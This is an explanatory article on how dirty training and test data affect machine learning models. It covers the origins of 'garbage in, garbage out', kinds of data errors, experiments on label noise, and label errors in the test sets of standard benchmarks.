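# Dirty training data and why "garbage in, garbage out" does not describe its effects

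## What "garbage in, garbage out" claims, and the kinds of dirty data

"Garbage in, garbage out" (GIGO) is a saying from the early years of electronic computing. It means that a computer given faulty input will produce faulty output, however well the machine itself works. People now apply it to machine learning, in which a program (the model) works out its own rules from examples (the training data). The saying then becomes a prediction that a model will be about as bad as the data it learned from. Experiments can test this prediction, but doing so requires more specific terms, because "garbage", or "dirty data", covers several problems that have little in common.

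### Where the phrase comes from

The idea is older than the phrase. Charles Babbage, the English mathematician who designed mechanical calculators in the nineteenth century, recalled that a member of each house of Parliament had asked him whether the machine would give right answers if someone put in wrong figures. Babbage could not understand the "confusion of ideas" behind the question. He did have a partial answer, which was that he could build his later Analytical Engine so that if someone stopped it and turned its number wheels to other digits, the next calculation would still be correct, but he considered this property useless.

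The earliest known printed use of the phrase is in an Indiana newspaper, *The Hammond Times*, of 10 November 1957, which Word Histories' *garbage in, garbage out* (2022) quotes at length. In it, William D. Mellin, an army computer programmer, explains that a sloppily programmed problem gets an incorrect answer because the machine cannot think for itself. So Mellin meant mistakes in the program. By October 1961 a Virginia newspaper was using the phrase about the information that a naval supply centre fed into its computer, and that meaning has lasted.

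Many books credit George Fuechsel, an IBM instructor, with coining the phrase. Atlas Obscura's *Is This the First Time Anyone Printed, ‘Garbage In, Garbage Out’?* traces this credit to an anonymous 2007 edit of Wikipedia. A book made the same claim three years later, and in 2011 Wikipedia cited that book as its source. In a 2004 blog comment, Fuechsel wrote that he had come up with the phrase in 1958 or 1959, while teaching IBM customers in New York, and had believed ever since that he coined it, but he also asked, "Did I?" The 1957 article shows that he was not the first to use the phrase, though he may well have come up with it independently. World Wide Words' *Garbage in, garbage out* treats the coiner as unknown and suggests the phrase was modeled on the accounting terms "first in, first out" and "last in, first out".

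The phrase drew an objection almost as soon as it appeared. In December 1961, W. E. Patton complained to the *Los Angeles Times* that data processing people had coined "Gigo" to defend their position. Patton argued that a proper system should include controls that ensure the right results.

### What it claims about machine learning

The saying still has plenty of support. Wang, Irion and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Practitioners' Views on Data Quality*, call it an apt summary of how much data quality matters, and link poor data to inaccurate predictions and biased outcomes. *From Garbage to Gold* (2026) describes it as the basis of the dominant way of preparing tables for machine learning, in which analysts treat errors, large numbers of columns and overlapping columns as problems that make one another worse.

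Some measurements fit "garbage in, garbage out." *Effects of Training Data Quality on Classifier Performance* (2026) reports experiments that degraded the training data of classifiers, which are models that sort inputs into categories, in several ways. Performance fell in much the same way each time, and in some cases it broke down entirely. The paper limits this conclusion to the one context it studied.

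"Garbage in, garbage out" implies that errors in the data pass through to the model roughly in proportion, so that a dataset twice as dirty gives a model about twice as bad and cleaning the data is the way to improve it. This is a stronger claim than that data quality has some effect on a model, which nobody disputes. The stronger claim was nearly a matter of logic for the computers of 1957, because they applied fixed instructions to each problem, and a wrong figure spoiled its own answer without affecting the next problem. In machine learning the examples shape the instructions, so the effect of one wrong figure is much less obvious.

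### How a model learns, and where bad data gets in

A model is essentially a long formula with adjustable numbers called parameters. Suppose its task is to name the animal in a photo. Each training example pairs a photo with a label, such as "cat". The training program runs the photo through the formula, compares the prediction with the label, and computes the loss, a number that is larger for worse predictions. It then shifts every parameter slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss and moves on to the next photo. After many rounds, the parameters are a compromise among the adjustments from all the examples, including the mislabelled ones.

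Language models, the kind behind chatbots, train in the same way, except that the model predicts the next word in a text and the word that follows serves as the label. A false sentence on a web page therefore works much like a wrong label on a photo. Pretraining is the first and largest stage and uses general text. Fine-tuning comes afterwards and uses a smaller, chosen dataset.

Developers measure how good a model is by scoring it on a test set, which consists of examples they kept out of training. Google's *Datasets*, a page of its machine learning course, recommends this because success on new examples is stronger evidence than success on examples the model was trained on. Developers traditionally make the test set by splitting one collection in two. This is easy, but both parts then reflect the habits of whoever assembled the collection.

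Bad data can enter at four points:

- **Training.** This is what people usually mean by dirty data. The volume is large, and few people ever look at most of it.
- **Fine-tuning.** The dataset is smaller, so each example is a larger share of it. Developers increasingly look for improvement in this later refinement of a model, according to heise online's *AI Safety Report 2026*, an article on the international expert report of that name.
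- **Test.** A wrong answer in the test set leaves the model exactly as it was. It changes the score, and so what people believe about the model.
- **Use.** A finished model still takes in data, such as a patient's record with a mistyped age.

The point of use is closest to what the operators of 1961 had in mind, but it has grown more complicated since. For *Rethinking Data Quality for AI-Driven Systems*, Gopinath, Bosch and Olsson (2026) interviewed 16 practitioners at nine organisations. One described a coding agent, a model that writes and changes software by itself, whose stored memory had become corrupted. Its training data was not at fault, and it responded strangely until someone cleared the memory and reloaded the code. Only three of the 16 discussed agent memory in any depth, so the interviews show that the problem exists but not how common it is. Faults can also pass from one point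 to the next, which researchers call a data cascade.

### Errors in a table

Data errors have been classified most thoroughly for tables. *A Catalog of Data Errors* (Bhadauria, Harmouch and colleagues, 2026) sorts 35 types of error into missing, incorrect and redundant data, and illustrates them with the database of an imaginary company. These six rows come from the company's employee table, slightly simplified.

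| ID | Name | Hire date | Department | Salary | Tax ID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 101 | John Taylor | (empty) | 10 | 40,000 | 56 897 086 787 |
| 102 | Eric J. Smith | (empty) | 40 | 67,000 | 12 345 678 901 |
| 103 | Jessica Jones | 14/03/2023 | 20 | -65,000 | 12 355 678 651 |
| 103 | Jessica J. | 14/03/2023 | 20 | -65,000 | 12 355 678 651 |
| 105 | Sara Moller | 01/08/2024 | 10 | 52,600 | 90 790 790 790 |
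| 107 | Marcus D'Angelo | Angelo 01/01/2023 | 10 | 205,000 | 80 977 797 708 |

Taylor must have started work on some date, so the empty cell is a missing value. Smith's tax ID is missing too, although the cell is full. He had not supplied one when he joined, and a placeholder went in because the database refuses blanks. Bhadauria and colleagues call this a disguised missing value. Software struggles to spot such values because they pass the format checks. (Why a value is missing also matters, since blanks may or may not depend on what the value would have been.)

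Among the incorrect values, Jones's negative salary is easy to catch with a simple rule. "Moller" is harder to catch because it is a real surname, but the employee's name is Müller and scanning software misread the ü. The software that entered D'Angelo's record mishandled the apostrophe and put half his name in the hire date. His department is also wrong. It is listed as 10 but should be 30, Security, and a check that only looks for valid department numbers misses the error because department 10 exists.

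Jones appears twice, so one of those rows is redundant. Duplicates make a dataset seem larger than it is. Bhadauria and colleagues give the example of a manager who wants a group of 200 employees from Berlin but, because some records are repeated, gets fewer than 200 people.

D'Angelo's salary of 205,000 is correct, but any statistical screening would flag it because most of the others earn between 40,000 and 80,000. Bhadauria and colleagues therefore separate data errors, where the record doesn't match reality, from error indicators, which are patterns that suggest an error but need someone's judgement. They count bias as an indicator. For example, a breast cancer dataset with few men in it may be complete, because few men get the disease. Cleaning a table by deleting whatever looks odd will remove some correct data along with the errors.

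The catalogue covers relational databases (linked tables) and leaves text and images to future work. Its definition of an error also assumes that each cell in a table should match one fact that it can be checked against. Prose and photographs can't be checked cell by cell.

### What text, images and benchmarks add

If a forum page asks which planet is the largest and the reply is "Saturn", the page contains an answer error, meaning that the input is ordinary but the answer is false. A page of cookie notices and search keywords is junk data, which is useless or unlike the target material but contains no false answer. Among photographs, an oak labeled "maple" is an answer error, and a picture taken with the lens cap on is junk data. Someone sorting by "quality" might throw out all four, although only the forum page and the oak pull the model towards a wrong answer to a question it may well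 be given again.

A shortcut is a feature (one input value that the model may use) that predicts the label in the collected data but not in the world. It can arise without any false record. Gopinath and colleagues mention that a driving model might associate a red light with moving forward. The employee table could also produce a shortcut. If the scanner that misreads ü served only the IT office, "Moller" would be good evidence that someone works in IT. A model trained to guess departments would use that evidence, and it would fail as soon as the company bought a better scanner.

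Leakage occurs when information from the test set, or copies of its examples, reaches the model during training. *A Survey on Data Quality Dimensions and Tools for Machine Learning* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a medical record, "Hunger – don't want to eat", that appears in both sets. In the catalogue's terms this is only a duplicate, but it inflates the test score because the model can get the item right from memory. The survey suggests keeping the overlap as low as possible, for instance under 10 percent, which seems generous. With 10 percent copies, a model that gets 80 percent of new items right and all the copies right would score 82 percent (0.9 × 80 + 10).

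Benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models, can also have a dirty grader, the program, test suite or model that decides whether an answer is correct. The grader can be wrong even when the questions are flawless. A grader that accepts only "0.5" marks the correct answer "1/2" wrong, and one that checks only whether a program runs will pass a program that outputs nonsense.

### Random and systematic error

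Any of these faults can be random or systematic. Random errors occur independently across examples and favour no particular wrong value, while systematic errors have a shared cause that makes many examples wrong in the same way.

Typing errors can be random or systematic. A finger slip that turns "Sara" into "Ssara" is random, and the next slip will probably produce a different error. A clerk who believes the name is spelled "Sera" makes a systematic error and will type it that way every time. The scanner's misreading of ü as o is systematic for the same reason.

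If *n* records share an error *b* and also have independent errors of typical size *s*, their average will be off by *b*, give or take about *s*/√*n*. Bhadauria and colleagues imagine time clocks whose small inaccuracies shift salaries by several tens of dollars between payroll runs. If the typical error is 30 dollars, the average over 900 payslips will be off by about 30/√900, or one dollar. They also imagine salaries entered in dollars in a column meant for euros. If a euro is worth 1.10 dollars, each of those salaries will be 10 percent too high, and so will the average over 900 of them.

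This matters for training because a model that predicts pay from job title learns roughly the average pay for each title. The argument applies to errors in the value being predicted. Random errors in an input do more harm because they weaken any relation the model could have found between that input and the value. "Random" describes the pattern of the errors, so random errors can be few or many.

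The pattern of the errors also affects whether a model can find them. An engineer told Gopinath and colleagues about lane markings that annotators had drawn in the wrong place in laser-scan data. No script could detect the mistake, and there were too many scans for people to check. So the engineer's team trained a model on all of them and looked for sequences where its loss was unusually high, reasoning that the annotations there were probably wrong. This should work for a mistake that differs from the annotations around it. But if the annotators misplace the same marking everywhere, the model learns the misplacement, the loss stays low, and the error remains in the data for the next round of training. Gopinath and colleagues call the method circular for this reason.

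### Good for one task and bad for another

Researchers on data quality mostly hold that whether data are dirty depends partly on who uses them and for what. Wang and Strong (1996), in *Beyond accuracy*, define data quality as "data that are fit for use by data consumers". To find out what that involves, they asked 355 business-school graduates, as data consumers, to rate the importance of 118 attributes of data. Accuracy ranked highest, but the ratings yielded twenty dimensions, and the full framework includes whether the data suit the task and whether people can interpret and access them.

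The same dataset can therefore be fine for one purpose and useless for another. *Sampling and Splitting Data*, a set of notes on a Google course, gives the example of search queries typed by bots, which belong in the training data for a spam detector but not in the data for improving search results for people. Wang and colleagues similarly contrast medical diagnosis, where accuracy and completeness might come first, with a recommendation system, which might put more weight on timely and relevant data.

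In the employee table, the empty hire dates don't harm a model that estimates salaries by department, but they ruin one that predicts which employees will leave and after how many years. An estimate of the total wage bill has to include D'Angelo's 205,000, while an analyst who wants the typical salary of a guard has good reason to drop it. Even the choice between real and artificial data depends on the task. One practitioner whom Gopinath and colleagues interviewed trusted computer-generated distance data more than outdoor measurements, because the outdoor measurements were unreliable and the computer-generated data was exact.

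Training and testing also count as different uses. One engineer accepted machine-made training labels that were good enough in most cases, and another practitioner described separate acceptance thresholds for training data and for validation data, the held-out examples developers use to check a model. A wrong training label is one of a great many influences on the model, but the same error in validation data causes a correct answer to be scored as wrong every time someone runs the test.

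## Image classifiers trained on mostly random labels

Labelling photographs by hand is slow and expensive, while the web supplies millions of images with labels nobody has checked. Researchers therefore have a practical reason to find out how many wrong labels, or how much "label noise", an image classifier can tolerate. In *Deep Learning is Robust to Massive Label Noise* (2017), Rolnick, Veit and colleagues trained models on data in which wrong labels far outnumbered right ones, and the models were still accurate.

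### The 2017 experiment

Rolnick and colleagues used three image collections: MNIST (handwritten digits), CIFAR-10 (small colour photos in ten classes such as cat, dog and truck) and ImageNet (photos in 1,000 classes). For each correctly labelled image, they added a set number of images with labels picked at random from all the classes. They then increased the number of randomly labelled images while keeping the number of correctly labelled ones the same. Some random labels are right by chance, so with ten digits and 100 random labels for each correct one, about 11 labels in every 101 are right, compared with 10.1 if all the labels were random.

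The models were standard neural networks. The training included no step to find or correct wrong labels. All the test images had correct labels.

| Images | Random labels per clean label | Accuracy of the best network |
|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 91% |
| CIFAR-10 | 10 | 85% |
| ImageNet | 5 | 70% (true class among the top five guesses) |

A network trained on MNIST with 89 percent of the labels wrong classified 91 percent of the test digits correctly. Larger networks did better than smaller ones. A single-layer perceptron classified only 40 percent correctly with the same share of wrong labels.

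Most of the random labels went to repeats of the same images, so each digit appeared once with its right label and about 100 times with random ones. Real collections rarely label the same image so many times. To check whether this mattered, Rolnick and colleagues took 2,500 correctly labeled digits and attached the random labels to other MNIST digits instead. The accuracy was essentially the same, though they ran this check only on MNIST.

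Random labels did less harm on irrelevant images than on the same number of CIFAR-10 photos. Photos from CIFAR-100, a collection with different classes, reduced accuracy about half as much as mislabelled CIFAR-10 photos did. Images of pure static did not reduce accuracy at any ratio of static to correctly labelled photos.

### Why the true label stays ahead

Suppose there are K classes, a share *e* of the labels is wrong, and the wrong labels fall evenly on the other K − 1 classes. Among many images of the digit 3, the share labelled "3" is then 1 − *e*, and the share labelled with any particular wrong digit is *e*/(K − 1). The true label is the most common one as long as

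1 − *e* > *e*/(K − 1).

Multiplying both sides by K − 1 and collecting the terms in *e* gives K − 1 > K*e*, or

*e* < (K − 1)/K.

When wrong labels are spread evenly over the other classes, the true class remains the most common label while the share of wrong labels is below 50 percent for two classes, 90 percent for ten and 99.9 percent for a thousand. With ten classes and 80 percent wrong labels, the true class has 20 percent of the labels and each other class has about 8.9 percent. When 100 random labels are added for every correct one, the true digit has 11 of every 101 labels (10.9 percent) and each other digit has 10 (9.9 percent). This makes 89.1 percent of the labels wrong, just below the 90 percent limit.

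A lead of one percentage point is enough because a classifier computes a probability for every class and picks the class with the highest. Training on noisy labels pushes those probabilities towards the shares of the labels, so an ideal model of the diluted MNIST data would give an image of a 3 a 10.9 percent chance of being a 3. The model would be very unsure, but its top answer would be right, and accuracy counts only the top answer. Drory, Avidan and colleagues (2018) observed this in trained networks in *The Resistance to Label Noise in K-NN and CNN*. With 30 percent of CIFAR-10 labels replaced at random, the typical output was close to 73 percent for the true class and 3 percent for each of the others, matching the label shares.

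Priebe, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *Deep Learning is Provably Robust to Symmetric Label Noise*, turned the argument into a proof that also covers ambiguous images. Let *p* be the probability that an image belongs to some class, and *q* the probability that its noisy label names that class. Then

*q* = *e*/(K − 1) + *p* × (1 − *e*K/(K − 1)).

The bracket is positive exactly when *e* is below (K − 1)/K. A larger *p* then always means a larger *q*, so the noise brings the probabilities closer together without changing their order. A model trained on the noisy labels will therefore approach the lowest error rate any classifier could reach on those images.

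The proof assumes that the noise is symmetric, meaning that every image has the same chance of a wrong label and every wrong class is equally likely. It also assumes that the network's estimates converge on the true values of *q* as the data grow, a property called L1-consistency, which earlier work had proved for certain networks trained in certain ways. The guarantee holds only in the limit of infinite data. In their tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10, Priebe and colleagues did not enforce consistency, and accuracy still declined only slowly until the noise came near 90 percent.

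### The price in data

With a limited dataset, chance can easily erase the true class's lead over its rivals if that lead is only one percentage point. In *Label Noise*, Zhu, Gangrade and colleagues (2024) worked out how much more data noisy labels require. They define relative signal strength as the true class's lead in the noisy labels divided by its lead in clean labels. For ten clearly distinct classes with 80 percent wrong labels, the lead shrinks from 100 points to 11.1, a ratio of 0.111. In the worst case, the extra error from limited data is proportional to 1/(ratio × √*n*) for *n* examples. Holding that error constant therefore takes 1/0.111², or about 81, times as many examples.

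This can be checked roughly against the 2017 experiment. With *a* random labels per clean one, the ratio is 1/(1 + *a*), so the total number of examples should grow as (1 + *a*)². To reach 90 percent accuracy on MNIST, Rolnick and colleagues needed about 2,000 clean digits with 10 random labels each and about 10,000 with 50 each. The total rose from about 22,000 to 510,000 examples, a 23-fold increase, which is close to the predicted (51/11)², or 21.5. The comparison uses only two points, both from the easiest of the three collections. The number of clean digits rose about fivefold, which fits the researchers' observation that the requirement grows slightly faster than the dilution.

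Random labels also weaken the signal in each training step. A training program handles examples in batches, 128 at a time in most of these experiments, and averages the adjustments computed from them. With 100 random labels for each clean one, a batch of 128 holds only one or two clean examples. The adjustments from the random labels favor all ten digits about equally and roughly cancel, which leaves a weak push towards the correct answers. Rolnick and colleagues describe this as a smaller *effective batch size*, since the noisy batch is about as informative as a much smaller clean one. Larger batches improved accuracy on noisy MNIST. When they simulated an infinitely large batch, by training on the average loss that the noisy labels would produce, accuracy did not fall at all as the noise rose. They recommend larger batches and smaller adjustment steps for noisy data.

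Rolnick and colleagues point out that clean labels are still always better than the same number of noisy ones, and that models still need to be tested on data that experts have checked.

### When the errors favour one wrong answer

Suppose 60 percent of the cat images in a ten-class dataset have the wrong label. If the errors are spread evenly over the other nine classes, 40 percent of the images are labelled "cat" and about 6.7 percent have each wrong label, so a model can learn to recognise cats. If all the wrong labels are "dog", the model learns to call cats dogs.

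More data makes this worse by increasing the model's confidence in the wrong answer. With 11 such cats, there is about a 25 percent chance that most of the labels are "cat". With 101 cats the chance is about 2 percent, and with 1,001 it is less than one in a billion.

Oyen, Hengartner and colleagues (2022) give the general rule in *Robustness to Label Noise Depends on the Shape of the Noise Distribution*. If the errors in each class are spread evenly over *s* wrong classes, accuracy collapses when the error rate passes *s*/(*s* + 1), however many classes there are in total. For *s* = 1, the threshold is 50 percent. They tested this on CIFAR-10 with 60 percent wrong labels, using CleanLab, a method that removes training examples with suspect labels. Accuracy was 82 percent when the errors fell on five wrong classes, 73 percent with two and 22 percent with one. Removing suspect examples can't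 help much once the most common label for a class is wrong, because the correctly labelled images then look like the mistakes.

Label errors can also do damage below these limits when they are more common in one class than the other. Priebe and colleagues cite an older result showing that if 20 percent of cats and 40 percent of dogs have the wrong label, the final error rate can be up to three times the best achievable, even with unlimited data. The damage comes from ambiguous photos, where a small excess of "cat" labels is enough to change the answer. If every photo were unmistakable, the best achievable error would be zero, so the final error would be zero too.

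### Errors concentrated among similar images

The limits above assume that every cat is equally likely to get a wrong label, but human annotators rarely make mistakes that evenly. Drory and colleagues give the example of someone sorting photos into cats and dogs who labels every poodle a cat. The error rate for dogs as a whole looks harmless because most dogs still have the right label, but the error rate for poodles is 100 percent.

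Drory and colleagues found that a network tends to give a new image the most common label among the training examples that resemble it. The label counts for the class as a whole matter much less. They changed 20 percent of the MNIST labels in two ways. When they changed labels at random, the network reached about 100 percent accuracy. When they chose groups of similar digits and gave each group one wrong label, accuracy was about 80 percent. In the second case, "garbage in, garbage out" is close to literally true, since 20 percent bad labels produced about 20 percent wrong answers.

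Oyen and colleagues also tested where wrong labels do the most harm, using artificial data made up of points on a plane in ten clusters, some of which overlapped. Mislabelling points near the border between two clusters did relatively little harm, because the right answer there was uncertain anyway. Mislabelling points deep inside a cluster did the most harm, because the class there would otherwise be obvious and a group of wrong labels creates a false border. With errors there, accuracy fell significantly when only 10 or 20 percent of the labels were wrong.

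Their results on photographs were milder. They made the label errors in CIFAR-10 depend on what each image looked like, but did not use the worst-case recipe. With 20 percent of the labels wrong, this made little difference compared with errors spread across the whole class. With 40 percent wrong and the errors falling on two wrong classes, a training method called MixUp reached 78 percent accuracy instead of 86.

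### Networks can memorise random labels

The year before the dilution experiment, *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) reported results that seem to contradict it. Zhang and colleagues replaced every label in CIFAR-10 with a random one and trained standard networks on the images. One network learned the random training labels with 100 percent accuracy. It scored 9.8 percent on new images, which is chance, compared with 86 percent when trained on the true labels. A larger network fitted 95 percent of more than a million random ImageNet labels. Training on random labels took only somewhat longer than training on real ones.

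A network can memorise wrong labels individually instead of averaging over them. When Zhang and colleagues randomised some of the training labels, the networks fitted all of them, right and wrong, and the error on new images rose steadily with the share of labels randomised.

Two differences between the experiments explain much of the gap. Zhang and colleagues kept the dataset the same size, so every wrong label replaced a right one. Rolnick and colleagues kept all the right labels and added wrong ones, and they argue that losing correct examples does more harm than adding incorrect ones. The repeated images in Rolnick and colleagues' data also had conflicting labels, which no network could fit all at once, while each CIFAR-10 image in the earlier experiment had only one label to memorize.

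Zhu and colleagues limited memorisation by freezing a network that had learned to describe images without using the noisy labels, then training only a linear classifier on its descriptions. Such a classifier has too few parameters to store many individual mistakes. Its accuracy stayed nearly flat as they added random errors to the labels, while a full network trained on the same labels got steadily worse.

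### Errors made by people

Wei, Zhu and colleagues (2021) studied human labeling mistakes in *Learning with Noisy Labels Revisited*. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to relabel the CIFAR training images. Three people labeled each of the 50,000 CIFAR-10 images. A single worker was wrong about 18 percent of the time, and workers confused trucks and automobiles far more than other pairs. In CIFAR-100, which has finer classes, the most common label for "streetcar", "shrew" and "pine tree" images was wrong. Some of the errors were debatable, as when a worker chose "man" for a photo of a man holding a flatfish and the official label was "flatfish".

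Wei and colleagues then made artificial noise with the same rate of confusion between each pair of classes, but with the errors placed on random images within a class. A standard network scored 4.5 to 6 points higher with this noise than with one worker's labels. The gap was 9 points when the human set used a wrong label wherever any of the three workers had given one, which made 40 percent of the labels wrong. Since the class-by-class rates were identical, the difference must come from which images people got wrong. The networks also memorised the human errors more easily, probably because people make mistakes on images that are misleading.

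Real human errors are still far from the worst case. On the set with 40 percent wrong labels, the standard network scored 78 percent, against 93 with clean labels. The frozen-network method of Zhu and colleagues scored 95.7 percent with the same wrong labels. Its network was pretrained on a large outside collection of images, so the comparison is uneven, but it suggests that most of the standard network's lost accuracy came from memorisation and that the correct answer was still recoverable from the labels. Zhu and colleagues estimate that a wrong label was the most likely one for at most about 4 percent of the images.

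Medical images are a harder test because labelling them takes expertise and experts disagree. Ma, Hou and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking Real-World Medical Image Classification with Noisy Labels*, tested ten published methods for handling label noise on seven medical image datasets, including retina photographs and chest X-rays. Performance fell substantially when the noise was heavy or came from real clinical labelling. They attribute this partly to class imbalance, since some conditions have far fewer images than others.

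### Errors made by models

Developers increasingly have a model write the labels. A model applies the same rule to every example, so its mistakes are likely to be systematic.

Khan and Misri (2026), in *How many LLM-labelled rows does a decision encoder need*, measured the effect of wrong labels on text instead of images. They trained a classifier to answer questions such as which department should handle a message, using 2,818 examples that a language model had written and labelled. Then they deliberately corrupted some of the labels. Random errors in 10 percent of the labels had no detectable effect, and random errors in 20 percent lowered accuracy by 3.4 points. Accuracy fell by 7.4 points when the same 20 percent were all changed to the option most easily confused with the right one. They estimated that the dataset with random errors was as useful as about 1,100 clean examples, and the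 one with confusable errors as useful as about 455.

Each figure comes from a single training run. Both error rates are well below the point at which the wrong label would become the most common, so the losses reflect the limited size of the dataset. With half as many examples, the same 20 percent of random errors caused a loss of 5.6 points. Confusability may not have been the problem. Khan and Misri did not test errors that all went to one unrelated label, and in the MNIST experiments of Rolnick and colleagues, errors skewed towards easily confused digits did slightly less harm than errors skewed towards random ones. Most of the difference may come from concentrating the errors on a single label.

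Khan and Misri also had a second, unrelated model label the test items. On questions with several named options, its labels differed from the originals 33 times, and 16 of those times it chose the confusable option. Random choice among the wrong options would give about 9. The sample is small, but it suggests that models' real labelling errors are of the more harmful kind more often than chance would predict.

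*From Theory to Decision Rule* (Xu, James and Ryu, 2026) compared medical image labels from BiomedCLIP, a model trained on pairs of medical images and text, with randomly corrupted labels at the same error rate. Results were measured by AUC, the chance that a classifier ranks a random positive case above a random negative one (0.5 is random guessing, 1 is perfect). AUC was lower with BiomedCLIP's labels than with the randomly corrupted ones, by 0.09 to 0.11 on tissue slides and by 0.08 to 0.20 on skin photographs.

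On chest X-rays, however, the model's errors were better than random ones by 0.03 to 0.04. BiomedCLIP could roughly tell normal X-rays from abnormal ones even when it could not name the disease, and random errors destroy that information. Systematic errors can therefore do less harm than random ones if they preserve some correct information.

Xu and colleagues split the final classifier's error into a chance term and a bias term. Any additional label reduces the chance term, but only expert labels reduce the bias term. The results on tissue slides fit this. Six networks of very different sizes, trained mainly on BiomedCLIP's labels, all reached an AUC between 0.841 and 0.865, so a larger network did not overcome the labeller's mistakes. Once there were about 100 expert labels, adding machine labels made the classifier worse. This happened at 20 to 50 expert labels on skin photographs and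 at 250 to 500 on chest X-rays.

Xu and colleagues therefore recommend adding the machine's labels only if the labelling model scores higher than a classifier trained only on expert labels, when both are tested on the same small set of expert-labelled images. This rule correctly predicted whether the extra labels would help or hurt in 39 of 42 comparisons.

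## Wrong labels in the test sets of ten standard benchmarks

In the experiments with random labels, the researchers assumed that the test images were labeled correctly. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller, 2021) estimates that on average at least 3.3 percent of the test labels are wrong in ten of the most cited public datasets (six of images, three of text and one of sound). A model that repeats one of these errors is marked correct, and developers use the resulting scores to choose between models.

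Two of the ten datasets have about 10 million and 50 million examples, so nobody could check every label by hand. Northcutt and colleagues picked out suspect labels with confident learning, which compares each label with the probabilities a model gives for that example. They then paid people to check the suspect labels.

### How confident learning finds suspect labels

*Confident Learning* (Northcutt, Jiang and Chuang, 2019) describes the method, which works with any classifier that produces probabilities and needs no labels known to be correct. The 2021 study used it because earlier comparisons, including the CleanML study of business tables, had found that it beat the alternatives.

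Suppose there are twelve photos, four labelled "cat", four "dog" and four "fox". The method starts with a model's probabilities for each photo. These must be out-of-sample, meaning that the model did not train on that photo, because a network that has memorised a wrong label will predict that label. The usual way is to split the data into four parts, train on three, collect probabilities for the fourth, and repeat until every photo has a set. The last column below shows each photo's true class, which the method never uses.

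| Photo | Given label | Cat | Dog | Fox | What it shows |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | cat | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | cat |
| 2 | cat | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.05 | cat |
| 3 | cat | 0.40 | 0.30 | 0.30 | cat, blurred |
| 4 | cat | 0.20 | 0.75 | 0.05 | dog |
| 5 | dog | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | dog |
| 6 | dog | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | dog |
| 7 | dog | 0.10 | 0.85 | 0.05 | dog |
| 8 | dog | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.75 | dog, a fox-coloured breed |
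| 9 | fox | 0.05 | 0.40 | 0.55 | fox |
| 10 | fox | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.55 | fox |
| 11 | fox | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0.45 | fox |
| 12 | fox | 0.05 | 0.90 | 0.05 | dog |

Next, each class gets a threshold, which is the average probability that the model assigns to that class across the photos labeled with it. The threshold is (0.90 + 0.90 + 0.40 + 0.20)/4 = 0.60 for "cat", 0.70 for "dog" and 0.40 for "fox". The fox threshold is low because the model is generally less sure about foxes.

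A photo counts as a likely dog if its dog probability reaches the dog threshold, and the same rule applies to the other classes. If it reaches two thresholds, it counts as the class with the higher probability. Photo 4 is labeled "cat" but counts as a likely dog. Photo 11 is labeled "fox" and counts as a likely fox, even though the model's top guess is "dog", because its dog probability of 0.50 is below the dog threshold and its fox probability of 0.45 is above the fox threshold. A simpler rule that flagged every label differing from the top guess would have wrongly flagged this photo. Photo 3 reaches no threshold, so the method leaves it out. The counts go into a table of given labels against likely true ones.

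| Given label | Likely cat | Likely dog | Likely fox |
|---|---|---|---|
| cat | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| dog | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| fox | 0 | 1 | 3 |

The simplest version of the method flags every photo off the diagonal, here photos 4, 8 and 12. The 2021 study used the table to estimate the number of errors, then ranked the examples by the probability of the given label minus the highest probability of any other class, lowest first. Scaling the counts in each row to add up to its four labels gives 1.33 + 1 + 1, or about 3.3 errors. The differences are −0.85 for photo 12, −0.55 for photos 4 and 8, and −0.05 for photo 11, so the top three are the same photos.

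If the twelve photos were training data, the method would drop the three flagged ones and give more weight to the remaining examples in any class that lost some. It estimates that there are 5.33 dogs in total, three of them correctly labeled, so each of those three would count 1.78 times. For test data, people review the flagged examples instead. A reviewer would see that photo 8 is a dog and keep its label.

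### What people found in the ten test sets

Northcutt and colleagues showed each suspect example to five workers on Mechanical Turk, next to sample pictures of the given class and of the class the model preferred. The workers chose the given label, the model's label, both or neither. If fewer than three of the five chose the given label, the label counted as an error. For the two largest datasets, the workers checked only a random sample. The check cost $1,623 in total.

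| Dataset | Contents | Flagged | Checked | Confirmed | Estimated errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | handwritten digits | 100 | 100 | 15 | 0.15% |
| CIFAR-10 | small photos, 10 classes | 275 | 275 | 54 | 0.54% |
| CIFAR-100 | small photos, 100 classes | 2,235 | 2,235 | 585 | 5.85% |
| Caltech-256 | photos, 256 classes | 2,360 | 2,360 | 458 | 1.54% |
| ImageNet | photos, 1,000 classes | 5,440 | 5,440 | 2,916 | 5.83% |
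| QuickDraw | doodles from an online game | 6,825,383 | 2,500 | 1,870 | 10.12% |
| 20news | newsgroup posts | 93 | 93 | 82 | 1.09% |
| IMDB | film reviews | 1,310 | 1,310 | 725 | 2.90% |
| Amazon Reviews | product reviews | 533,249 | 1,000 | 732 | 3.90% |
| AudioSet | sound clips | 307 | 307 | 275 | 1.35% |

On average, the workers confirmed 51 percent of the suspected errors. The 3.3 percent is the unweighted average of the last column, and it falls to 2.6 percent without QuickDraw.

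The 2,916 errors in ImageNet were of several kinds. For 1,428, the workers agreed that the model's label should replace the original. For 597 they thought both labels fitted, for 293 they thought neither did, and for the other 598 there was no majority.

### Where the method goes wrong

Some suspect labels are correct, but their images are hard to recognise. The labels that workers upheld included those of a close-up of part of an old sewing machine and an airplane photographed from inside its cockpit. A model can be confidently wrong about such a picture. The threshold for a class such as foxes rises if the model is overconfident about foxes in general, but it can't compensate for overconfidence about one odd photo, as with photo 8.

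The method can also miss mislabelled examples. If the model had given photo 4 a dog probability of 0.65, the photo would have fallen below the threshold and nobody would have looked at it. The 2019 paper proves that the method finds every error exactly, but only if the model's errors on each example stay within limits and the labelling mistakes depend on the class alone. If annotators label every poodle "cat", as in the example from Drory and colleagues, the mistakes depend on the individual photo, and a model trained on those labels may well predict "cat" for poodles too. *Understanding Intrinsic Robustness Using Label Uncertainty* (2021) reports that on CIFAR-10 the label errors that confident learning identified did not match the ones that people recognised.

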